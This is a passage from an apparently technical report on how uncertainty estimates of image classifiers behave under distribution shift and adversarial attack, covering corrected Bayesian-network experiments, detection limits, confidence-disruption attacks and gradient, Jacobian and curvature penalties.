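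On clean scans, the ensemble was only slightly more accurate than one network. The overlap between predicted and true tumour regions, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.003 to 0.007 depending on the region, and the calibration error fell by about 0.01. Shet and colleagues then degraded the scans with noise, blur, contrast changes and a bias field, a smooth variation in brightness across the image that MRI scanners can produce. Under the most severe bias field, the single network's overlap fell from 0.900 to 0.882 and its calibration error rose by about 25%. Its own uncertainty rose by only about 5%, while disagreement among the three networks rose by about 23%. Under severe blur, this disagreement rose by about 31%.

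The ensemble was therefore much more useful for warning of possible errors than for improving the answers. The percentages make this contrast look somewhat larger than it is, because Shet and colleagues measured disagreement as a variance, which is a squared quantity. As standard deviations, the increases would be roughly 11% and 14%, still more than twice the single network's response under the bias field. The figures are also averages over all 271 scans, so they do not show how reliably disagreement would identify one bad scan among patients whose tumours differ. Within a scan, uncertainty became slightly worse at locating the wrong voxels under corruption, falling from about 0.87 to 0.86 on the same scale as the detection scores above. Disagreement seems better suited to flagging a whole scan for review than to showing a radiologist where the errors are. All the corruptions were artificial,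 and a new scanner may change images in other ways.

Choosing the threshold for abstention is also difficult, because developers usually set it on clean data. Conformal prediction offers a guarantee by outputting a set of classes large enough to contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works with any classifier and needs only a held-out sample to calibrate the set size. But the guarantee is an average over all inputs, and it assumes that the held-out sample and later inputs are interchangeable. Hofman and colleagues tested the average on medical images that several experts had labelled. The sets contained the sampled label about 90% of the time, but they covered at least 90% of the experts' votes for only 74% of images. Distribution shift makes later inputs differ from the held-out sample, so the guarantee no longer holds.

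Abstention also makes a network less useful as its inputs shift further from the training data. If fog makes a vehicle's camera network uncertain about every frame, a correctly set threshold will reject every frame, and the vehicle will need a driver or a safe way to stop.

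## What happens to uncertainty estimates under attack

An attacker can compute exactly which change will do the most harm, whereas the blur, noise and brightness changes in the tests above were not chosen with that aim. Several research groups nevertheless expected uncertainty estimates to remain reliable under attack too.

### Why uncertainty might expose an attack

Natural images lie on or near the data manifold, a thin set within the space of possible inputs. Almost any list of 3,072 random numbers, shown as an image, looks like static. An adversarial perturbation resembles no natural variation, so it should push an image slightly off the manifold. A model that represents what it has not learned should then assign the image high epistemic uncertainty, and the system could abstain.

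Early results were encouraging. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2017 detector that measured how much a CIFAR-10 network's predictions varied under dropout. It caught 96% of adversarial examples and raised false alarms on 1% of clean images. *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019) lists robustness to adversarial inputs among the benefits of evidential networks that predict continuous quantities. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018) derives conditions under which an ideal Bayesian network would have no adversarial examples.

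Averaging the predictions of several networks could help, as a small example shows. Suppose inputs have two coordinates and all the data lie on the line $x_2 = 0$. Near one data point, two networks that fit the data equally well compute the scores $2 + 3x_2$ and $2 - 3x_2$, where a positive score means the correct class. On the line, both give the correct class a probability of 0.88. If an attacker moves $x_2$ to 1, the first network's probability rises to 0.99, but the second's falls to 0.27 and its answer is wrong. The average is 0.63, so the pair still answers correctly, and the disagreement between them is a warning. The average also has zero gradient at the start, because the two networks' gradients cancel, so the attacker has no slope to follow there.

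Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, proved that this cancellation occurs in general, in the limit of infinite data and infinitely wide networks. In that limit a fully trained network has zero loss everywhere on the data manifold. The loss doesn't change along the manifold, so any gradient must be perpendicular to it. For almost every data point, and every network with a perpendicular gradient $v$ there, some other set of weights gives the same outputs on the manifold and the gradient $-v$. If the prior favours neither set, both have the same posterior probability, because they fit the data equally well. The gradients then average to zero:

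$$\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})}\left[\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right] = 0.$$

This is narrower than robustness, because adversarial examples may still exist some distance away, as in other cases of gradient masking. The theorem also requires the exact posterior, and Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rigorously determine how close a real network is to the limit.

Carbone and colleagues therefore tested real networks on MNIST, with a budget of 0.1. Under PGD, a network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo kept 97.0% accuracy and one trained with variational inference kept 93.8%. As a control, they randomly added or subtracted 0.1 at each pixel, which lowered the first network's accuracy to 85.0%, further than PGD had. They took this as confirmation that the gradients had vanished, but Athalye and colleagues had listed the same pattern as a warning sign of gradient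 masking. The results also showed a second sign from that list, since the one-step FGSM attack lowered accuracy slightly more than PGD did, to 96.0%. In a longer version of the work, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) added attacks that use no gradients and again found the Bayesian networks substantially more robust than ordinary ones.

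### The corrected experiments

*Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) examined the published code for these experiments and found three faults, all of which weakened the attack.

The code applied the softmax function twice. A Bayesian neural network averages probabilities, so its output has already been through a softmax, but standard attack software is written for raw scores and applies the softmax again. If the network is certain of the correct class among ten, the second softmax turns its probability of 1 into $e/(e+9) = 0.23$. If the network is certain of a wrong class, the correct class gets 0.09 instead of 0. The loss the attacker tries to raise then varies only between 1.46 and 2.46, when it should start at 0 and have no upper limit.

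The code also averaged the wrong thing. With $p_s$ as the probability that network $s$ gives the correct class, it followed the first of these two directions when it should have followed the second:

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \nabla_x\left(-\log p_s\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \nabla_x\left(-\log \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p_s\right).$$

The gradient of $-\log p_s$ is $-\nabla_x p_s / p_s$. In the first version, a network that gives the correct class 0.01 therefore counts 90 times as heavily as one that gives it 0.9, for the same change in probability. The attack spends its effort on networks it has already fooled, although the system's answer depends on the average. (In the infinite limit the two directions coincide on the data manifold, because all the networks agree there.)

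The last fault was numerical overflow. The networks produced such large scores that the computer rounded many gradients to zero. Croce and Hein had found the same problem in a CIFAR-10 defence. Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while computing the attack and tested the resulting images on the unmodified network.

| MNIST | Reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, FGSM | 96.0% | 11.62% |
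| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, PGD | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational inference, FGSM | 93.6% | 51.45% |
| Variational inference, PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable because the corrected figures use a budget of 0.3 and 40 PGD steps, against 0.1 and 15 steps in the original. Some of the fall therefore comes from the stronger attack. On FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, both groups used a budget of 0.1, yet Carbone and colleagues reported 82.6% under PGD for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, while Feng and colleagues measured 6.7% on a network of their own. An ordinary network scored 8.0%. These results suggest that the budget isn't the main reason for the fall.

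Feng and colleagues also trained larger networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with the usual budget of 8/255. One of their methods, function-space variational inference, fits a distribution over the functions a network computes instead of over its weights.

| CIFAR-10 | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 94.1% | 26.5% | 4.2% |
| Variational inference | 94.8% | 37.2% | 5.3% |
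| Function-space variational inference | 93.5% | 43.9% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary network | 93.5% | 24.0% | 4.7% |

Anyone who had stopped at FGSM would have concluded that Bayesian methods help a good deal. Under PGD there is no advantage left.

Feng and colleagues accept the theorem in the infinite limit but dispute the experiments, and they object that the theorem doesn't seem to describe the networks people actually train. The gradient-free tests do little to support the original claim, since a search that finds few adversarial examples is weak evidence when PGD finds them for nearly every image. However, Feng and colleagues could run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo only on a network with about 100,000 parameters, and a larger network with a more faithful posterior might behave differently.

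### Detecting attacked images

A network that misclassifies attacked images could still be useful if its uncertainty rose on them. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, reported that epistemic uncertainty from dropout helped to detect adversarial photographs of cats and dogs. Feng and colleagues found the double softmax in this code too, along with two other errors. The network's normalisation layers, which rescale values using averages over many images, were still in training mode, so they took their averages from the current batch. Each batch held only clean, only noisy or only attacked images, so the averages could reveal which kind it was. The code also clipped the noisy comparison images' pixel values at 1, although their scale ran to 255. This erased nearly all their content, so they looked alike and had very low uncertainty.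 With these errors corrected, detection was no better than chance, and epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty.

Feng and colleagues mixed clean and attacked images in equal numbers, rejected the most uncertain first and averaged the accuracy over all rejection rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and a detector that rejected every clean image first 12.5%. On CIFAR-10, the three Bayesian methods scored 77% to 85% under FGSM but only 20% to 23% under PGD. Under PGD, the attacked images had lower uncertainty estimates than the clean ones, although the attack was designed only to change the label. A two-stage attack, which first changes the label and then uses 40 more steps to lower the uncertainty, reduced scores slightly further in most cases. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was an exception on MNIST, still scoring 60% under the two-stage attack,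 but it fell to 41% on FashionMNIST.

Ledda and colleagues explain why an attack on the label can also lower the uncertainty. As the image approaches the boundary between two classes, the sampled predictions disagree more. Once it has crossed, further steps raise the probability of the wrong class until all the samples agree on it. PGD continues taking steps until it reaches that point. FGSM takes a single step and may well stop in the uncertain zone, which would explain the good detection results in studies that relied on FGSM.

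Other researchers had found the weakness earlier. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, bypassed ten detection methods, including the dropout detector with the 96% detection rate. Their attack on the dropout detector succeeded 98% of the time but needed notably large perturbations. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, attacked a Gaussian process classifier, the kind of model that SNGP approximates in its output layer. They found that the classifier's confidence and uncertainty could both look normal when its answer was wrong.

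Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, ran similar tests on four kinds of network that output a Dirichlet distribution: evidential, prior and posterior networks, and single networks trained to imitate an ensemble. They expected larger perturbations to be easier to detect. They measured detection with a score on which random guessing gets 0.50 and the worst possible ranking gets 0.31, if there are as many clean images as attacked ones. On CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.2, the posterior network scored 0.67 and the evidential network 0.47. With a budget of 4, their scores fell to 0.31 and 0.43. The posterior network did much better on a table of sensor readings from electric motors, scoring 0.99 at the largest budget. It relies on estimating the density of the training data, which Kopetzki and colleagues suggest works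 better for tables than for images.

### Detection and classification are nearly equally hard

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that, if computing time doesn't matter, a detector robust to perturbations of a given size can be turned into a classifier robust to perturbations half that size. The advantage of detection over correct classification is therefore limited to a factor of two in perturbation size, even though a detector only has to flag an attacked image, not classify it.

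A detector is robust at budget $\epsilon$ on an image $x$ if it accepts $x$ and classifies it correctly, and either rejects or correctly classifies every input within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Tramèr turns such a detector into a classifier that never abstains and is robust at $\epsilon/2$ on $x$. Given an input $\hat{x}$, the classifier runs the detector and uses its label if there is one. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for any input that the detector accepts, and uses the label the detector gives that input.

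Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ to $\hat{x}$, at most $\epsilon/2$ away. A search within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for an input the detector accepts must succeed, because $x$ is one such input. Any input it finds is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from $x$, and the detector correctly labels every input it accepts within that distance, so the resulting label is correct. The argument resembles the standard result that an error-correcting code can correct half as many errors as it can detect.

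The theorem gives a quick check on published claims. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed accuracy of 75% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.9. If that were true, a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45 would exist, but the best known classifier had 30% at that budget. Tramèr found that the claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. Most of the detectors' designers had tested them only against fixed attacks that took no account of the detector.

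The construction is impractical as a classifier because finding an accepted input near $\hat{x}$ requires solving an optimisation problem over a neural network, which is intractable in general. A fast detector could therefore exist even if no equally robust fast classifier does. Tramèr replies that researchers know of no way to turn extra computation into robustness, and that the limiting factor seems to be data. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but falls short on new ones. Results for certified methods are also close to the predicted factor of two, with a detector reaching 37% robust accuracy for a budget of 8/255 and a classifier reaching 39% for 4/255.

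Conversely, Tramèr shows that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ yields a detector robust at $\epsilon$, which rejects an input if any point within $\epsilon/2$ gets a different label. Doubling the perturbation budget is still useful, but this detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust.

### Attacks on the uncertainty itself

An attacker may target a network's uncertainty estimate rather than its predicted label. Ledda and colleagues distinguish two such attacks. An overconfidence attack lowers the reported uncertainty, so that a system acts on errors it should have referred to a person. An underconfidence attack raises it, so that, for example, a doctor has to recheck scans that the network had classified correctly. Both use the same tools as PGD but optimise the uncertainty instead of the loss. One of their overconfidence attacks pushes every sampled prediction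 towards the class that is already the most likely.

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that changes a network's confidence but none of its predicted labels. The attack perturbs each image in a single step, lowering the network's confidence if its prediction is correct and raising it if the prediction is wrong. If the step would change the label, the attack halves it and tries again, up to 15 times. Monitoring the network's accuracy would not reveal the attack, which reverses the confidence ranking that selective prediction depends on.

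They measured the damage on ImageNet by the average error rate over all levels of abstention. For a network with 77.67% accuracy, such as the EfficientNet in the table, a random ranking would score 0.223. The worst ranking, which places every error ahead of every correct answer, would score 0.558.

| Average error rate | No attack | Budget 0.0005 | Budget 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.070 | 0.269 | 0.555 |
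| Ensemble of five ResNet-50s | 0.064 | 0.155 | 0.523 |
| Ensemble of ten ResNet-50s | 0.063 | 0.134 | 0.511 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.069 | 0.292 | 0.553 |
| EfficientNet-B0, adversarially trained | 0.073 | 0.145 | 0.570 |

The larger budget, 0.005, is only 1.3 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, but it brings EfficientNet almost to the worst possible ranking. Nearly all of the most confident fifth of its answers were wrong. Ensembles and the adversarially trained network resisted the smaller budget better, but neither withstood the larger one. Dropout didn't help. For MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, the score rose to about 0.62 with or without dropout.

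These perturbations are so small that saving the images in an ordinary file would round many of them away. That offers little protection, because Galil and El-Yaniv's attack also worked with a budget of 0.05 when the attacker could see only the network's labels and computed the gradients on other networks. It raised ResNet-50's score to 0.457 and the five-member ensemble's to as much as 0.381. A more serious obstacle is that the attacker needs each image's correct label to know whether to raise or lower the network's confidence. An attacker without the labels would need a good classifier to supply them, or could raise confidence for one class and lower it for another regardless of the correct label. For instance, a borrower might want to make a lender's model more confident in every approval.

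Attackers can also target images unlike the training data, which uncertainty estimates are supposed to catch. Feng and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10, perturbed photographs of house numbers to lower the networks' uncertainty about them, and mixed the photographs with clean CIFAR-10 images. The scores, on the same scale as in their detection test, fell from between 77% and 81% to about 15%. The networks rejected the CIFAR-10 images and accepted the house numbers. Kopetzki and colleagues found the same weakness in Dirichlet networks, both when they made unfamiliar images look familiar to the network and when they did the reverse.

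### Adversarial training of Dirichlet networks

Kopetzki and colleagues then tried to repair these networks by adding images to their training that were perturbed by PGD attacks on the label, PGD attacks on the uncertainty, or random noise. Training on label attacks made the predicted classes more robust but did not make any of the four designs better at detecting attacked images.

To test whether training had made the split between familiar and foreign images more robust, they used randomised smoothing, a certification method. It runs the network on many noisy copies of an image, takes the majority result and computes a distance within which no perturbation can change that result. The table shows the evidential network at the lowest noise level, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the foreign data. The last column gives the share of images with a wrong result that the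 method still certified as stable.

| Added training images | Familiar, certified correct | Foreign, certified correct | Certified wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% | 54.9% | 43.0% |
| Random noise | 58.9% | 92.9% | 39.5% |
| Label attacks | 29.4% | 96.6% | 68.3% |
| Uncertainty attacks | 38.6% | 77.9% | 61.2% |

Both kinds of adversarial training made the network more likely to label any image foreign, so it recognised foreign images better and familiar ones worse. Random noise improved all three figures here, but not for every design and noise level. With noise, the share of familiar images certified for the prior network fell from 83.2% to 1.5%. Some of these changes come from the threshold separating familiar from foreign images, which Kopetzki and colleagues set separately for each network using clean validation data. No training method produced a network that did equally well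 on both kinds of image.

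## Penalising sharp changes in the output

A smoothness penalty changes the function a network learns, whereas uncertainty estimates are meant to flag the network's wrong answers. The penalty adds a term to the training loss that is large wherever a small change in the input would change the output a lot, so training favours weights for which the output changes slowly. The simplest penalties require only the ordinary training images and the gradient with respect to the pixels, which attackers also use.

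### From the worst case to a penalty

Close to an image $x$, the loss roughly follows its tangent. Writing $g$ for the gradient $\nabla_x L$, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss to

$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i \delta_i g_i.$$

If no entry of $\delta$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in size, each term of the sum is largest when $\delta_i$ has size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as $g_i$. It then adds $\epsilon |g_i|$, so the largest loss within the budget is about

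$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \epsilon \lVert \nabla_x L \rVert_1.$$

FGSM computes the perturbation that reaches this maximum. Adversarial training minimises the left side by training on adversarial examples, while a gradient penalty minimises the right side without constructing any. If all 3,072 entries of the gradient have size 0.01 and the budget is 8/255, the penalty is 0.96.

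Other budgets need other norms. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, show that the penalty should use the dual of the norm that limits the attacker:

$$\lVert g \rVert_* = \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le 1} \sum_i \delta_i g_i.$$

For an $\ell_p$ budget, the penalty uses the dual norm, which is the $\ell_q$ norm with $1/p + 1/q = 1$. An $\ell_2$ budget therefore gives an $\ell_2$ penalty. An $\ell_1$ budget gives a penalty on the largest absolute entry of the gradient, because the attacker does best by using the whole budget on the most sensitive input value. In a linear classifier, the gradient of the score is the weight vector, and *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) shows that adversarial training then acts as a penalty on the dual norm of the weights.

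Gradient penalties predate the study of adversarial examples. In 1991 Drucker and LeCun added the squared $\ell_2$ norm of the input gradient $g$ to the loss, hoping to improve accuracy on new data, and called the method double backpropagation. The same penalty can be derived from an adversarial attack. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) replaces the fixed limit on the attacker's perturbation $\delta$ with a term that penalises each perturbation. If that term is $\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 / (2\lambda)$, the attacker's maximum net gain is, to first order, $\lambda \lVert g \rVert_2^2 / 2$, which is Drucker and LeCun's penalty.

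This argument relies on a linear approximation, so it should hold for small attack budgets and may fail for large ones. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested it by training small CIFAR-10 networks with $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ gradient penalties, with one-step adversarial examples and with seven-step PGD. They attacked all the networks with a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, about 1.3/255. At equal clean accuracy, the penalised networks were about as robust as those trained on adversarial examples. The choice of penalty norm made little difference, because the two gradient norms rose and fell together.

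A weakness in the same experiments was that gradients were much larger on test images than on training images, and the difference grew as training went on. Larger images also increase gradients. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, at the start of training, the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient in common networks grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so doubling an image's width and height doubles the norm. This growth persisted after training on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to as much as 256 pixels a side, and only strong adversarial training removed it.

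### Penalising the loss or the scores

Double backpropagation is so named because it runs backwards through the network twice. The first pass computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and the second differentiates the norm of that gradient with respect to the weights. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, avoid differentiating twice. They approximate the norm by moving the image a short distance along the gradient and dividing the change in loss by the length of the step. With this method they trained networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards.

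Penalising the gradient of the loss can be unreliable, because training can shrink this gradient just by scaling up the scores, as in the earlier example of gradient masking. If there are two classes, the correct score leads by 3, and the gap changes by 1 per unit of input, then multiplying both scores by 5 cuts the size of the gradient from 0.047 to 0.0000015. The penalty almost vanishes, but every decision stays the same. Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019), in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, likewise note that penalising the gradient of the loss may do little for examples the network already classifies well, so they penalise the gradient of each output instead.

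The Jacobian penalty follows the same idea. The Jacobian $J$ is the table of all derivatives $\partial z_c / \partial x_i$, with one row for each class score and one column for each pixel value. The penalty is the sum of its squared entries, $\lVert J \rVert_F^2$. Multiplying the scores by 5 now raises the penalty 25-fold. But computing the full Jacobian takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 passes for ImageNet.

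Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, estimate the sum from a single pass. They draw a random vector $v$ of length 1 with one entry per class, and use

$$\lVert J \rVert_F^2 = C \, \mathbb{E}_v \left[ \lVert v J \rVert_2^2 \right],$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. For example, suppose there are two classes and two inputs, and the rows of $J$ are (3, 0) and (0, 4). The exact sum is 25. The random vector (0.6, 0.8) gives $vJ = (1.8, 3.2)$, with a squared length of 13.48, and so an estimate of 26.96. Other draws fall above or below 25 and average out over a batch of images. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual on MNIST and about twice as long for a larger network on CIFAR-10. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, had already used this estimate and lost no accuracy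 compared with the exact sum. They also found it better to penalise the scores than the probabilities.

On MNIST, the penalty cut the norm of the Jacobian from 32.9 to 1.1 and left clean accuracy at about 99%. The network resisted random noise better than networks trained with dropout or weight decay, a standard penalty on the size of the weights. It also did better under PGD than an adversarially trained network. But Hoffman and colleagues had trained that network on one-step examples with a budget of at most 0.01, or 2.6/255, and tested both with budgets of up to 32/255, so the comparison provides little evidence about stronger adversarial training. Under a natural distribution shift, to digits from another collection, the penalty raised accuracy only from 80.4% to 81.3%, whereas weight decay alone raised it to 83.3%.

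A cheaper approach penalises each layer separately. Gu and Rigazio did this in 2014 because they could not afford the full Jacobian. DREG, which Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, tested in 960 training runs, is a recent version:

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{\ell=1}^{N} \sum_i \phi'\!\left(a_i^{(\ell)}\right)^2 \lVert W_i^{(\ell)} \rVert_2^2.$$

Here $N$ is the number of layers, $a_i^{(\ell)}$ is the weighted sum of inputs to unit $i$ of layer $\ell$, and $W_i^{(\ell)}$ holds the weights of that sum. Each unit applies the activation function $\phi$ to its sum and passes on the result. The penalty is therefore largest for units with large weights whose sums fall where $\phi$ is steep.

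Researchers disagree about whether to penalise sensitivity layer by layer. If one layer multiplies differences by 10 and the next divides them by 10, the network is no more sensitive overall, but a layer-wise penalty still counts the factor of 10. Hoffman and colleagues object that such penalties restrict what the network can learn, and cite earlier reports of lower clean accuracy and only marginal gains in robustness. Martnishn, however, considers amplification inside the network a fault in itself, one that a penalty on the input gradient cannot detect.

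The DREG results do not settle this. Average accuracy over eight datasets was 76.70% with DREG, 76.43% with spectral normalisation, 76.36% with an input-gradient penalty and 76.27% with no regularisation. The networks had only two or three hidden layers. DREG's largest advantage over the average of the other methods was 1.29 percentage points, on handwritten digits with 40% of the training labels wrong. That experiment tests resistance to wrong labels, not to changed inputs. On heart signals with added noise, the advantage was 0.07 points. Martnishn did not test adversarial perturbations and warns against extending the results to them.

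### Noise and softened labels

Training on noisy copies of the images also penalises sharp changes, as Bishop showed in 1995. Let $\eta$ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value. The noise is as often positive as negative, so the first-order change in the loss averages to zero and the second-order change remains:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(x + \eta)\right] \approx L(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} \sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

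For a network with one output $f$ and the squared-error loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(f - y)^2$, each second derivative is

$$\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 + (f - y) \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

If the network fits the data well, its errors $f - y$ average to about zero, and the last part largely disappears. This leaves $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2} \lVert \nabla_x f \rVert_2^2$, a penalty on the squared norm of the output's gradient. Adding small noise to the training images therefore has nearly the same effect as adding this penalty to the loss.

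The penalty is very weak, however. Suppose the linear score from the start of the report, with 3,072 weights of size 0.01, gives exactly the right output. Noise with $\sigma = 8/255$ adds about 0.00015 to the average squared-error loss. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 adds 0.46, 3,072 times as much. To match the attacker, the noise would need a standard deviation of 1.74 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and nothing of the image would be left. This fits the result of Goodfellow and colleagues, whose network remained almost as vulnerable to FGSM after training on noise. Noise is more effective in randomised smoothing, which also adds it at test time.

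Janvier and Meunier (2026), in *Unrolled gradients in disguise*, find a similar link in networks that predict how a physical system develops. Such a network takes its own predictions as new inputs, so a small error can grow exponentially over a long run. They show that Jacobian penalties and training on points interpolated between observations both approximate parts of a method that trains on whole simulated runs and needs much more computation. They also point out that the network's Jacobian has to match that of the real system, so making it small is not enough. In a chaotic system, nearby states drift apart, and a network that is too smooth fails to reproduce this. Image classification is easier in this respect, since the correct answer should stay the same for every small perturbation.

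Label smoothing smooths the training targets rather than the network's output. It takes a small amount of target probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all the classes. With ten classes and a smoothing level of 0.1, the targets are 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss is then lowest when the correct score exceeds each of the others by $\ln 91$, or about 4.5, whereas with ordinary labels it keeps falling as the gap grows. Label smoothing therefore discourages larger gaps on the training images, but it doesn't limit how fast the scores change around them, so the gap could be 4.5 at a training image and negative at a distance of 8/255 from it.

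### A flat point is no guarantee

A gradient penalty controls the slope at the training images, but an attacker moves away from them. Suppose the loss at an image has a gradient of zero and, along one pixel value, a second derivative of 2,000. If the loss is quadratic, a step of 8/255 along that pixel raises it by

$$\frac{1}{2} \times 2000 \times \left(\frac{8}{255}\right)^2 \approx 0.98.$$

If the correct class had a probability of 0.9, the loss rises from 0.11 to 1.09 and the probability falls to 0.34, which makes the answer wrong when there are two classes. The gradient penalty at this image is still zero, so it does nothing to correct the error during training.

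An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change every pixel at once, so a much smaller second derivative than 2,000 can do the same damage. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 covers a distance of 1.74, and along such a direction a second derivative of 0.65 raises the loss by 0.98, as much as a second derivative of 2,000 does when only one value moves by 8/255.

The example also shows how a penalty can mask gradients without inflating the scores. FGSM does not change this image, because the gradient is zero and so is its sign, and PGD does not move if it starts from the image itself. A random starting point would usually let PGD move, since the gradient is already 20 when the sensitive pixel has changed by 0.01. But training might satisfy the penalty by making the loss flat in a small region around each training image and leaving it steep or rippled outside. Even attacks with random starts could then follow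 misleading slopes. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, warn that small gradients can give a false sense of robustness for this reason.

A more careful version of the first-order formula shows what is missing. Let $\gamma$ be the largest gap between the loss and its tangent anywhere within the budget:

$$\gamma = \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \left| L(x + \delta) - L(x) - \sum_i \delta_i g_i \right|.$$

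Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss $L$ at input $x$, and let $\gamma$ be the largest gap between the loss and its linear approximation when each input coordinate changes by at most $\epsilon$. No perturbation within this budget can raise the loss above $L(x) + \epsilon \lVert g \rVert_1 + \gamma$. A gradient penalty lowers only the middle term. In the earlier example, the middle term is zero and $\gamma$ is 0.98, if the loss is flat in all other directions. Finlay and Oberman's theoretical bounds similarly require both a small gradient and a limit on how quickly the gradient changes nearby. Local-linearity penalties, such as the one Qin and colleagues proposed in 2019, also reduce $\gamma$, but finding the perturbation with the largest gap requires a search similar to an adversarial attack.

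Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues calculated how curvature affects the distance to an error. Let $c$ be the rise in loss needed to change the answer, and $\nu$ the largest second derivative in any direction. If the loss is quadratic, the smallest perturbation that changes the answer has an $\ell_2$ length of at least

$$\frac{\lVert g \rVert_2}{\nu} \left( \sqrt{1 + \frac{2 \nu c}{\lVert g \rVert_2^2}} - 1 \right).$$

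As the gradient shrinks to zero, this approaches $\sqrt{2c/\nu}$. In the two-class example the loss has to rise by 0.59, so a perturbation of 0.024, or about 6/255, is enough. Shrinking the gradient cannot raise this limit, but reducing the curvature by a factor of 100 would raise it tenfold.

They had noticed that adversarial training reduces curvature. Before such training, with a budget of 4/255, a CIFAR-10 network had 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under PGD. Afterwards the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. When the loss is nearly linear, one step finds almost everything that twenty steps find. To test whether low curvature was the cause of the robustness or a by-product, they penalised curvature directly, with a method they call CURE. It compares the gradient at the image with the gradient a short distance away:

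$$\lVert \nabla_x L(x + hz) - \nabla_x L(x) \rVert_2^2,$$

where $z$ is the FGSM direction scaled to length 1 and $h$ is the distance. They chose this direction because the loss tends to curve most strongly along it. The penalty takes two backward passes, while strong adversarial training takes about ten. They applied it for 20 passes through the data to networks that were already trained. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a budget of 8/255 and 20 PGD steps.

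| Training | ResNet-18, clean | WideResNet, clean | ResNet-18, PGD | WideResNet, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 94.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CURE | 81.2% | 83.1% | 36.3% | 41.4% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 87.3% | 43.7% | 45.8% |

Low curvature therefore appears to account for much, but not all, of the benefit of adversarial training. The robustness also held up in two checks for gradient masking. PGD with 100 steps lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack was weaker, lowering it only to 44.5%. These tests predate AutoAttack, which might well have given lower accuracies.

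### The ImageNet result and smooth activation functions

For years gradient penalties seemed inferior to adversarial training. Finlay and Oberman had called their penalty competitive, but Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) write in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* that no earlier penalty had shown competitive performance on ImageNet. They returned to the plain $\ell_1$ penalty and applied it to a Swin Transformer, a modern image network that divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another.

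They started from a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it for 100 more passes through the data with the loss

$$0.8\, L + 1.2\, \frac{\epsilon}{0.225} \lVert \nabla_x L \rVert_1, \qquad \epsilon = \frac{4}{255}.$$

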